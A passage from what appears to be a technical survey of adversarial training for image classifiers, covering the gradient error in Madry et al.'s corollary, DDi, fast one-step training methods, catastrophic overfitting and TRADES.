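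For logistic regression, we can check directly that the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the attacked input, provided no weight is zero. The worst-case loss is $\log(1 + e^{\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x + b)})$, and its gradient with respect to $w$ is $p\,(\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w) - yx)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class at the attacked input. If we attack first, with $\delta^* = -y\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and then differentiate the ordinary loss at $x+\delta^*$, we get $-p\,y\,(x+\delta^*)$, which is the same vector because $y^2 = 1$. If some weight $w_i$ is zero, the $i$-th input value has no effect on the score, so every allowed $\delta_i$ gives the same loss. The worst-case loss has a kink there because $|w_i|$ does.

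### The error in the corollary

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion in Corollary A.2. They claimed that for any maximiser $\bar\delta$, unique or not, if the gradient $\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\bar\delta)$ is not zero, its negative is a descent direction for $\phi$, meaning that a short enough step along it lowers the worst-case loss.

Their proof sets $h = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\bar\delta)$ and applies Danskin's formula. Since $\bar\delta$ is one of the maximisers, the maximum in the formula is at least $h\cdot h$, so

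$$\phi'(\theta; h) \ge \|h\|_2^2 > 0.$$

This is correct, but it concerns the wrong direction. It proves that the worst-case loss rises when the weights move along the gradient, whereas training moves them against it. For a function with an ordinary gradient, a rise one way implies a fall the other way. A function with a kink can rise both ways. Along $-h$, Danskin's formula gives

$$\phi'(\theta; -h) = -\min_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta),$$

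which is negative only if $h$ has a positive inner product with the gradient at every maximiser. Knowing the gradient at one of them is not enough.

The argument does work for an attacker who wants to lower the loss. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) applies Danskin's theorem to a minimum over inputs, where the directional derivative is the smallest of the derivatives at the inputs that attain that minimum. Moving the weights against the gradient $h$ at any one of these inputs gives a directional derivative of at most $-\|h\|_2^2$, because the other inputs can only make it lower.

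Latorre, Krawczuk, Cevher and two co-authors found the error and published a counterexample in 2023. Cevher's lecture course *Mathematics of Data* (2023) gives a very simple one. Let $g(\theta,\delta) = \theta\delta$, with a single weight $\theta$ and $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$. The worst-case loss is then $\phi(\theta) = |\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$, every $\delta$ maximises $g$. The gradient with respect to $\theta$ at $\delta = 1$ is 1, so by the corollary, lowering $\theta$ from 0 should lower $|\theta|$, but it raises $|\theta|$.

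One might object that $\theta = 0$ is already the best possible weight, so that no direction could have worked. A second weight removes this objection. Let

$$g(\theta,\delta) = \theta_1 + 2\delta\theta_2, \qquad \phi(\theta) = \theta_1 + 2|\theta_2|,$$

again with $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$, and start from $\theta = (0,0)$. Every $\delta$ ties at a loss of 0. Suppose that the attack returns $\delta = 1$, where the gradient is $(1, 2)$. Subtracting 0.1 times this gradient moves the weights to $(-0.1, -0.2)$. The loss at $\delta = 1$ falls to $-0.5$, as intended, but the loss at $\delta = -1$ rises to 0.3, and this is the new worst case. A smaller learning rate doesn't help: a step of size $t$ raises the worst-case loss by $3t$, however small $t$ is. Yet moving along $(-1, 0)$ lowers it by $t$. The update protected the network against one attack by exposing it to another, although a direction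 that helped against both was available.

### Combining several attacks in one update

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, propose a remedy that they call Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). It uses the gradients at several maximisers instead of one. Suppose the attack has found $M$ of them, with weight gradients $u_1, \dots, u_M$. DDi looks for the shortest vector that is a weighted average of these gradients:

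$$v = \sum_{m=1}^M \alpha_m u_m, \qquad \alpha \text{ minimises } \Big\|\sum_{m=1}^M \alpha_m u_m\Big\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to } \alpha_m \ge 0,\ \sum_{m=1}^M \alpha_m = 1 .$$

The weights then move along $-v/\|v\|_2$. In the two-weight example, the gradients at $\delta = 1$ and $\delta = -1$ are $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$. Their shortest average is $(1, 0)$, so DDi moves the weights along $(-1, 0)$, the direction of steepest descent.

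When the shortest average $v$ is nonzero, moving along $-v$ lowers the loss at all $M$ attacks at once, because every gradient $u_m$ satisfies $v\cdot u_m \ge \|v\|_2^2$. If some gradient didn't, shifting the average slightly towards it would give an average shorter than $v$. If $v$ is zero, no direction lowers the loss at all $M$ attacks. For $|\theta|$, this happens at the minimum, $\theta = 0$, where the gradients at $\delta = 1$ and $\delta = -1$ cancel.

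All of this depends on the attack finding the relevant maximisers. If it had found only $\delta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$ in the two-weight example, the gradients would have been $(1, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$, and their shortest average would have been $(1, 1)$. A step against that average would still have raised the worst-case loss. In practice, DDi runs PGD from several starting points on each image in a batch, which multiplies the computation per update by roughly $M$.

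*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* compared DDi with PGD on CIFAR-10, using networks with smooth activation functions instead of ReLU and without batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network by their average and spread over the current batch. In these networks, DDi raised robust accuracy faster than PGD early in training, and training was more stable. However, Latorre and colleagues report that PGD training of networks with both ReLU and batch normalisation, the kind people use in practice, still performs better, and that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher's seminar slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, list momentum, which carries over part of the previous update, as another component the theory leaves out. In a lecture course, Cevher concludes that in practice "the lack of descent does not seem to matter".

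A later test on text raises doubts about whether DDi's gains reflect real robustness. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) applied DDi to a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, with three attacks of three steps each per update. The model's accuracy under an attack that swaps words for synonyms was 61%, but it fell to 23% when the attacker rescaled the model's logits before searching for adversarial examples. In the same test, accuracy fell from 53% to 21% for an ordinary classifier trained without attacks but with every gradient rescaled to the same length. DDi also rescales its gradients to a fixed length. This made the model extremely confident, which disrupted the attacker's search, a form of gradient masking also seen in image classifiers. Without the gradient rescaling, the DDi model's average confidence on attacked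 reviews dropped from 99.9% to 86%.

Some of the benefit was real, though. With five attack steps instead of three, DDi kept 31% accuracy against the stronger test, compared with 25% for five-step PGD training, although results varied by almost five points between runs. Repeating the CIFAR-10 comparison with PGD gradients rescaled in the same way would help separate the effect of DDi's direction from that of its step length.

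### Why a single attack may be enough

Both counterexamples start exactly at a tie, and there is good reason to think that training rarely does. Under Danskin's assumptions $\phi$ is locally Lipschitz, meaning its slope is bounded near any point. Such a function has a gradient everywhere except on a set of measure zero, which randomly chosen weights would almost surely miss. Wherever $\phi$ has a gradient, the argument above for a unique maximiser applies to every maximiser, so they must all have the same weight gradient. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) proves this equality for general min-max problems by extending a result of Milgrom and Segal. Corollary A.2 is therefore true for almost all weights, provided that the loss is smooth and the attack finds a true maximiser.

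So ties are harmless unless the tied attacks have different gradients. Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network has harmless ties. Its first layer learned to apply a threshold to each pixel, so pixels too dark for the attacker to raise above the threshold have no effect on its output. All the changes the attacker can make to such a pixel therefore give the same loss and the same gradient.

The "almost all" is less reassuring than it seems, because training takes steps of finite length. If the two-weight example starts slightly off the tie, at $\theta = (0, 0.05)$, then $\delta = 1$ is the only maximiser and the worst-case loss is 0.1. A step of 0.02 against the gradient lowers the loss to 0, but a step of 0.1 overshoots the kink at $\theta_2 = 0$ and raises it to 0.2. The closer the weights are to a tie, the shorter the step has to be.

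Minimising a maximum also tends to push the weights towards ties between attacks. While one attack is clearly the worst, updates lower its loss until another attack is equally bad. The minimum of $|\theta|$ is a tie, and in logistic regression the $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ term pulls small weights towards zero, where it has kinks. Near-ties also seem to be common in real networks. In Cevher's seminar slides, as in Mądry and colleagues' restarts, distant attacks reach similar losses. Liang and colleagues add that the usual radius is often much larger than an attacker needs to change the answer, so whole regions of the ball can consist of maximisers or near-maximisers.

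A better defence of ordinary training is that it can lower the worst-case loss over several steps even if some of them raise it. In the two-weight example, the first update moved the weights from $(0, 0)$ to $(-0.1, -0.2)$ and raised the worst-case loss to 0.3. The next attack gives $\delta = -1$, where the gradient is $(1, -2)$. Another step of 0.1 moves the weights to $(-0.2, 0)$ and lowers the worst-case loss to $-0.2$. Two DDi steps of the same length lead to the same point. Ordinary training zigzags across the kink, but each pair of steps lowers the worst-case loss.

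If $g$ is convex in $\theta$ for every $\delta$, this holds in general. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses the convex form of Danskin's theorem, in which the gradient $u$ at any maximiser is a subgradient of $\phi$. This means that $\phi(\theta') \ge \phi(\theta) + u\cdot(\theta'-\theta)$ for all $\theta'$. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the best weights. Expanding the square and applying the inequality shows that a step of size $\eta$ against $u$ satisfies

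$$\|\theta - \eta u - \theta^\circ\|_2^2 \ \le\ \|\theta-\theta^\circ\|_2^2 - 2\eta\,\big(\phi(\theta)-\phi(\theta^\circ)\big) + \eta^2\|u\|_2^2 .$$

For a small enough $\eta$, the middle term outweighs the last one, and the weights get closer to the best ones even if the worst-case loss rises. This is enough for convergence if the learning rate shrinks suitably over time. But the loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, so the inequality can fail, and guarantees over many updates are harder to prove. The zigzag suggests, but doesn't prove, that training a deep network suffers little when single updates fail to lower the worst-case loss.

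### Kinks in the network itself

Danskin's theorem also assumes that the loss at each fixed input is smooth in the weights, but ReLU introduces kinks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the kinks have measure zero, so training will never encounter them.

That would be a good reply if the inputs were random, but the attack chooses them, and it may choose a kink. Take a single weight $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$ and let

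$$g(\theta,\delta) = \tfrac12\theta - |\delta-\theta|,$$

which two ReLU units can compute, since $|z| = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. For every $\theta$ the worst change is $\delta = \theta$, exactly on the kink. The worst-case loss is $\tfrac12\theta$, with gradient $\tfrac12$. An attack that stops slightly above the kink, at $\delta = \theta + 0.001$, gives a gradient of $\tfrac32$. One that stops slightly below it gives $-\tfrac12$, and the update then raises the worst-case loss. Both attacks come within 0.001 of the true maximum.

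Liang and colleagues state a version of Danskin's theorem for losses with kinks, which replaces gradients with sets of generalised gradients. Its main extra condition is Clarke regularity, which requires the ordinary one-sided slope at each kink, in any direction, to equal the largest slope in that direction at nearby points. The V-shaped kink of $|z|$ meets this condition, but the upside-down V of $-|z|$ does not. A ReLU unit that feeds into the loss with a negative weight creates an upside-down kink, so ordinary networks do not satisfy the condition in general.

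*Conservative parametric optimality and the ridge method for tame min-max problems* (2021) gets further by using conservative gradients. Unlike standard generalised gradients, these obey the usual rules of calculus even for the kinked functions that make up neural networks. The paper shows that a suitable version of the formula for differentiating a maximum yields a conservative gradient, and it lists adversarial training among the applications. This gives the formula a stronger mathematical justification for kinked networks, but it still requires exact maximisers.

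### When the attack misses the maximum

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that Danskin's theorem "does not strictly apply" to adversarial training, because PGD may miss the maximum, but that the training works well in practice.

A failed attack can leave the weights unchanged. Liang and colleagues give the example $g(\theta,\delta) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta\delta)^2$ with $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$, starting from $\theta = 1$. The worst change is $\delta = 1$, where the weight gradient is 2, and a descent step using that gradient would lower the loss. At $\delta = 0$ and at every negative $\delta$, the loss is flat, so an attack that starts there stays there, and the weight gradient is zero. With a random start, this happens to half of all attacks. In this example it only slows training, because the other half move the weight in the right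 direction.

It gets worse when the attack climbs the wrong peak. The one-dimensional loss that defeated PGD earlier had a peak of height 1 at $\delta = -1$ and one of height 2 at $\delta = 1$, and 62.5% of random starts led to the lower one. Add a weight that trades the two peaks against each other:

$$g(\theta,\delta) = -\delta + \mathrm{ReLU}(4\delta-1) - \theta\delta .$$

The lower peak now has height $1+\theta$ and the higher one $2-\theta$. At $\theta = 0$, raising $\theta$ lowers the worst-case loss. An attack that finds the true maximum gives a gradient of $-1$, so the update raises $\theta$. An attack that ends on the lower peak gives $+1$, so the update lowers $\theta$ and raises the worst-case loss. Most attacks end on the lower peak, so the average gradient is positive, at $+0.25$, and the average update lowers $\theta$.

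If training continues, $\theta$ falls to about $-1$, where PGD starts to find the higher peak from every starting point. By then the worst-case loss has risen from 2 to 3, although $\theta = 0.5$ would have lowered it to 1.5. Meanwhile, the average loss that the attack finds has fallen from 1.375 to about 1.125. On the training curve this looks like steady improvement, which Mądry and colleagues took as a sign of success.

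*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* also considers the case where the attack finds only a local maximum of the loss. It restricts the attacker to a smaller set $S'$ around that point, within which the local maximum is the true maximum. The weight update then lowers the worst-case loss over $S'$. In the example, the loss does fall on the side of the lower peak, but it rises in the rest of $S$, which the threat model also includes.

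In the example, giving each attack a second random start and keeping the better of the two attempts reduces the failure rate to 39% and changes the average gradient to $-0.22$, which has the right sign. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarts during training, because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up. These new starts spread the attacks over different peaks, but an update from a failed attack still gets as much weight as one from a successful attack. How much this matters depends on how unequal the peaks are. The 100,000 restarts on real networks ended at nearly equal losses, which suggests that very unequal peaks are uncommon, at least among those that PGD can find.

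## The complete training loop and its cheaper versions

Adversarial training runs the attack step and then the weight update on every minibatch, the small random group of images from which training computes one update. With a $k$-step PGD attack, the whole loop looks like this:

```
start from random weights θ
for each epoch (one sweep through the training data):
    for each minibatch of labelled images (x_i, y_i):
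        for each image i:
            δ_i ← random point in the ε-ball
            repeat k times:
                g_i ← gradient of L(θ, x_i + δ_i, y_i) in the input
                δ_i ← clip(δ_i + α·sign(g_i), −ε, ε)
                δ_i ← clip(x_i + δ_i, 0, 1) − x_i
        θ ← θ − η · average over i of ∇_θ L(θ, x_i + δ_i, y_i)
```

With $k = 7$ attack steps and minibatches of 128 images, the network processes all 128 images together, each with its own change $\delta_i$. Seven forward and backward passes build the attacks while the weights stay fixed. An eighth pass computes the gradient with respect to the weights at the attacked images, and the optimizer then updates the weights once. Ordinary training needs only that last pass, so adversarial training takes about $k+1$ times as much computation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch has 391 minibatches and requires 3,128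 passes, compared with 391 in ordinary training.

Measured training times were close to this factor. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists 780 minutes for ordinary training of a large CIFAR-10 network and 5,418 minutes for seven-step adversarial training. It also notes that one earlier project needed 128 graphics processors for ImageNet.

### Mądry and colleagues' results

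Mądry and colleagues trained with seven attack steps of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10 ($\varepsilon = 8/255$) and 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST ($\varepsilon = 0.3$). In 2017 their MNIST network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under their strongest attack, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. With ordinary training, the same network reached 95.2% on clean images and 3.5% under attack, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points.

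"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" compared a standard network on CIFAR-10 with one whose layers were ten times as wide. Both could fit clean training images almost perfectly, with a loss of about 0.004. When trained against PGD, the narrow network still had a loss of 1.11 on attacked training images, while the wide one reached 0.02. The paper's explanation is that a robust classifier must keep its decision boundary outside a whole box around each image, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images alone. The gain on test images was much smaller, with accuracy under PGD rising from 43.7% to 45.8%.

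"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" starts its MNIST capacity experiments with a tiny network, with two filters in the first layer and four in the second, and repeatedly doubles its size. Some small networks learned to classify well in ordinary training but predicted a single class for every input after PGD training. An attack can't change the output of a network that ignores its input. If such a network gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 1/10, its average loss is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ under any attack. If a small network can't get its worst-case loss below 2.3 by using the input, ignoring the input is its best solution to the min-max problem.

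### What a weak attack does to training

When Mądry and colleagues replaced PGD with FGSM in the loop, the wide CIFAR-10 network scored 95.1% against FGSM but 0.0% against PGD, slightly worse than a network with no defence. This failure did not show in the training loss, which was 0.006 on the attacked training images, compared with 0.022 for the network trained with PGD. FGSM training had lowered the loss on FGSM examples without lowering the worst-case loss.

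The network also did better on attacked images than on clean ones, where it scored 90.3%. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, so the change can reveal the label, an effect called label leaking. Mądry and colleagues attribute it to the very restricted set of changes that FGSM produces. At smaller radii, they found FGSM adequate for training because the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar changes.

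### Free adversarial training and YOPO

The PGD loop makes seven backward passes whose only product is a better attack. A backward pass that reaches the input can also deliver the gradient with respect to the weights. Free adversarial training, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, uses both gradients from every pass:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big).$$

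One pass gives only one attack step per image, so the loop repeats each minibatch $m$ times in a row and cuts the number of epochs by a factor of $m$, which keeps the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training. However, each attack is slightly out of date, because the loop computes $\delta$ for the weights before the latest update. Each new minibatch also starts from the $\delta$ left over from the previous minibatch, which contained different images.

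With $m = 8$, free training took 785 minutes and reached 86.0% clean accuracy and 46.3% under 20-step PGD with ten restarts. Seven-step PGD training reached 87.3% and 45.5%. Too few repeats weaken the attack, and with $m = 2$ robust accuracy was only 33.4%. Going from eight to ten repeats lowered clean accuracy by two points and did not improve robustness.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, save passes in another way. The change $\delta$ enters the network only through the first layer, $f_0$. By the chain rule, the input gradient is therefore $p \cdot \partial f_0/\partial\delta$, where $p$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. Computing $p$ takes a pass through the whole network, while the other factor takes little compute. Their method, YOPO-$m$-$n$, recomputes $p$ in each of $m$ rounds and takes $n$ attack steps per round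 with $p$ fixed. It then sums the weight gradients from all rounds and updates the weights once. On a wide CIFAR-10 network, YOPO-5-3 reached 47.98% accuracy under 20-step PGD after 476 minutes of training, compared with 47.04% after 2,713 minutes for ten-step PGD training.

YOPO's extra steps, which update $\delta$ with $p$ frozen, may contribute little. If the first layer is a plain convolution, it is linear, so $\partial f_0/\partial\delta$ is constant, and $n$ of these steps of size $\alpha$ end exactly where one step of size $n\alpha$ would. YOPO would then differ from PGD by taking fewer, longer steps and by using the weight gradients from the intermediate attacks, which would make it closely related to free training. Shafahi and colleagues got 48.03% from free training once they used the same network and minibatch size.

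### One step from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, noticed that free training takes full FGSM steps but produces networks that resist PGD. One difference from plain FGSM training is that free training starts each attack from a nonzero $\delta$. They therefore drew $\delta$ uniformly from the ball, took a single sign step of $1.25\varepsilon$, clipped the result and updated the weights. This needs two passes per minibatch.

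They also borrowed two general techniques for fast training, half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises steadily and then falls back to zero. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with these techniques, at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The test attack is PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
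| FGSM, no random start | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.1 |
| Free, $m = 8$ | 78.38 | 46.18 | 20.9 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

In Wong and colleagues' own table, their method is 4.6 points behind PGD training, although they call the two equally effective. Their result matches the older figure of 45.8%, which came from a different network and training schedule. Most of the speed-up also comes from a narrower network and the general techniques rather than from FGSM. Those changes cut PGD training to 69 minutes, from 4,966 for Mądry and colleagues' original code on the same machine. The time per epoch closely follows the pass count, at 13 seconds for free training, 25 for FGSM and 105 for seven-step PGD, a ratio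 of about 1 to 2 to 8.

On ImageNet, at a radius of 2/255, the method reached 43.4% accuracy under PGD after 12 hours of training, while free training took 52 hours to reach the same result. Attacks alone can't prove that a network is robust, but for small MNIST networks at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an exact verifier proved 96.8% of the test digits robust after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. Verification at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ would have taken too long.

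### Catastrophic overfitting

The two rows with 0.00% are examples of what Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting. Training goes well at first, then accuracy under PGD drops to zero within an epoch or two, while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high or rises. The drop also happens on the training images, so it is not a failure to generalise. Catastrophic overfitting also differs from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines gradually, as *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) points out.

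Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in finer detail, using FGSM training without a random start on CIFAR-10. In a run measured once per epoch, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% between one epoch and the next. In a second run with frequent checkpoints, the fall took about 75 minibatches. Over one interval of 100 minibatches, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine of the angle between the FGSM and PGD changes fell from 0.82 to zero, so the training attack no longer approximated the direction of the stronger attack.

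A weak attack can miss this collapse. Robust accuracy measured with three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while the collapse was happening. That attack can change a value by at most 6/255, which is less than the radius. Wong and colleagues recommend running five-step PGD on one minibatch of training images after each epoch and stopping when the accuracy suddenly drops. Stopping early kept their FGSM run without a random start at 38.9% robust accuracy, though clean accuracy was only 71.1%.

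### The role of local linearity

FGSM finds the worst change if the loss is linear across the ball. Suppose instead that the loss along the line from the image, at $t = 0$, to the FGSM corner, at $t = 1$, is $4t(1-t)$. The gradient at the image points towards the corner, so FGSM goes there and finds a loss of zero, although the loss halfway along is 1. FGSM training evaluates the loss only at the corner, so no update removes the hump, and bending the loss this way is an easy way to defeat the training attack. As this account predicts, Wong and colleagues found that PGD's changes lay more in the interior of the ball on collapsed networks and mostly near its boundary on healthy ones.

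There are at least three explanations of why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that the attacks need to be varied. After a step of $\varepsilon$ from a uniform start, about half of the perturbation's values are at their limit and the rest are spread between zero and the limit. After a step of $2\varepsilon$, every value is at its limit, and the run with that step size collapsed, as the table shows.

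*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), by Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion, argues that the length of the change matters more than variety. A random start makes the final change shorter on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. The typical length is $\sqrt{2/3}$, or 82%, of FGSM's with a step of $\varepsilon$, and 89% with a step of $1.25\varepsilon$. To test whether variety matters, they trained with a modified ten-step PGD attack and got 50.6% robust accuracy, against 50.5% for the standard version. They concluded that variety is not crucial. This is good evidence for strong attacks, but it doesn't show whether variety helps a weak one.

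*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes that the random start mainly helps a network recover after it begins to collapse. In its experiment, a network trained using FGSM without a random start stayed robust as long as a few minibatches of PGD training followed each collapse.

A random start gives limited protection against collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start only delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10, from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a random start fails at larger perturbation radii.

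Their own remedy, GradAlign, penalises curvature directly. It adds to the loss a multiple of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is a uniformly random point in the ball and $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The penalty is zero when the gradient points the same way throughout the ball, as it does for a linear loss. Lowering it means differentiating a gradient, which takes extra passes.

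### Fast-BAT: an attack that moves with the weights

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, start from the fact that the attack depends on the weights. If $\delta^*(\theta)$ is the change that the attack returns, the full derivative of the training loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L + \frac{d\delta^*(\theta)^\top}{d\theta}\,\nabla_\delta L .$$

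The second term is zero for an exact maximiser, which agrees with Danskin's theorem. A one-step attack rarely finds the maximum, so the second term could matter. In FGSM, the term is still zero because a tiny change in the weights almost never flips the sign of a gradient entry, so the perturbation stays the same.

Their method, Fast-BAT, removes the sign. It moves from a starting point $z$ along the gradient itself, projects back into the ball, and includes the second term in the weight update. To keep this affordable, it assumes that the loss has no curvature in the input, which is roughly true of ReLU networks away from their kinks. The update becomes

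$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha_1 \nabla_\theta L - \frac{\alpha_2}{\lambda}\,\nabla_{\theta\delta} L\; H\,\nabla_\delta L ,$$

where $1/\lambda$ is the attack's step size, $\nabla_{\theta\delta}L$ describes how the input gradient changes with the weights, and $H$ keeps only those input values that have not reached their limits. The last term is also what one gets by differentiating $\tfrac{1}{2}\|H\nabla_\delta L\|_2^2$ with the attack held fixed. So although its inventors present Fast-BAT as free of explicit regularisation, it acts much like a penalty on the input gradient wherever the attack still has room to move.

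On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Fast-BAT reached 45.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, GradAlign 43.2% and FGSM with a random start 41.9%. At 16/255, these accuracies fell to 18.8%, 18.0% and 12.5%, and Fast-BAT's clean accuracy of 68% was ten points above GradAlign's. An epoch took 61 seconds with Fast-BAT, 75 with GradAlign and 23 with FGSM, so Fast-BAT and GradAlign lose much of the time that one-step attacks save.

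### Later remedies

Some remedies need no extra computation. N-FGSM draws its random start from a ball twice as large and skips the clipping after the step. *SORA* (2026) lists others that choose a separate step size for each image or start each attack from changes found in earlier epochs.

In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) used a loss from certified training, which is based on a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss. They found that training with more PGD steps makes this upper bound smaller, as would be expected if the resulting networks are closer to linear. They then added the bound to the loss of one-step training. With suitable tuning, this prevented catastrophic overfitting in the standard test settings, and in some of them it matched or beat five-step PGD training. For large radii on CIFAR-10, with shallower networks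 and longer training, even training on the bound alone beat ten-step PGD training. They also designed ForwAbs, a penalty that has a similar effect but takes less compute, requiring one additional evaluation of the network.

Recent explanations of what goes wrong inside the network differ. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, a collapsing network loses almost all the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger pattern in the input. In this comparison, the training attack is the trigger.

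Pan looks at the weights instead. Along a straight line from a running average of recent weights to the collapsed weights, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by about 70%. Gradient descent on that loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back. The averaged weights stayed robust throughout, which suggests resetting the weights to their average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value.

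Pan added this rule to a one-step method, which collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the rule and in none of the four with it. Only one of the runs with the rule triggered a reset, so the evidence that a reset rescues training comes largely from that run and its controls. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, the same run ended at 7.9%. The rule also fails for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

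Pan's comparison tests many of these methods on one benchmark, with a radius of 8/255 and accuracy measured by AutoAttack. The benchmark scores each run using the weights that did best on held-out images, so a run that collapses late in training can still score well.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 37.3 | 16.6 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.1 | 21.4 |
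| Free | 44.3 | 21.8 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8 | 24.9 |
| GradAlign | 48.0 | 25.4 |
| FGSM started from earlier changes | 49.9 | 26.3 |
| One-step method with resets | 50.5 | 27.2 |
| Multi-step PGD | 44.3 | 21.4 |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.5 | 26.9 |

Averaging the weights adds about six points to PGD training on CIFAR-10, more than most changes to the attack do. A one-step method that beats plain PGD training therefore may not solve the inner problem any better. The best one-step method now matches PGD training with averaging in about half the time, 1.05 hours compared with roughly 2.

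### TRADES: a different outer objective

All these methods train on attacked images alone or change how the loop finds them. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and five co-authors introduced in 2019, changes the objective itself. A classifier can fail on an attacked image because it gets the clean image wrong, or because it gets the clean image right and an allowed change alters the answer. TRADES gives each kind of failure its own term:

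$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of class probabilities, and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $q$ departs from $p$ and is zero when they are equal. The number $\beta$ sets the balance between accuracy on clean images and stability under attack.

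Suppose there are two classes, and an attack lowers the probability of the correct one from 0.9 to 0.6. The clean loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23, so with $\beta = 6$, a common choice, the total is about 1.46, most of it from the divergence. The divergence does not use the label. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 both before and after the attack, the divergence is zero and only the clean loss of 2.3 remains. With $\beta = 0$, TRADES is ordinary training. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the best network approaches one that gives the same probabilities for every image.

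TRADES requires two changes to the loop. The attack maximizes the divergence instead of the cross-entropy loss, and it must not start at $\delta = 0$, where the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The weight update uses both the clean and the attacked image, which brings the total to about $k+2$ passes. The faster loops also work with TRADES. In *You Only Propagate Once*, ten-step TRADES training on CIFAR-10 took 633 minutes and reached 86.1% accuracy on clean images and 44.5% under 20-step PGD. With YOPO as the inner step, training took 259 minutes and reached 87.8% and 46.1%, respectively.

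## What has been proved about convergence

Every version of the training loop lowers the loss that its own attack finds. A convergence theorem would describe where the weights end up and how high the worst-case loss is there. Researchers have proved such theorems for several simplified settings, and have also proved that no efficient algorithm can solve one natural version of the min-max problem in general, assuming widely held beliefs about computation are correct.

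### What the loop could converge to

The best outcome would be a global minimum of the robust risk. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) defines a global minimax point as a pair of weights and an attack in which the attack is the worst possible for those weights and no other weights have a lower worst-case loss. Such a pair always exists when the loss is continuous and the weights and the attack come from closed, bounded sets. Finding one is NP-hard in general.

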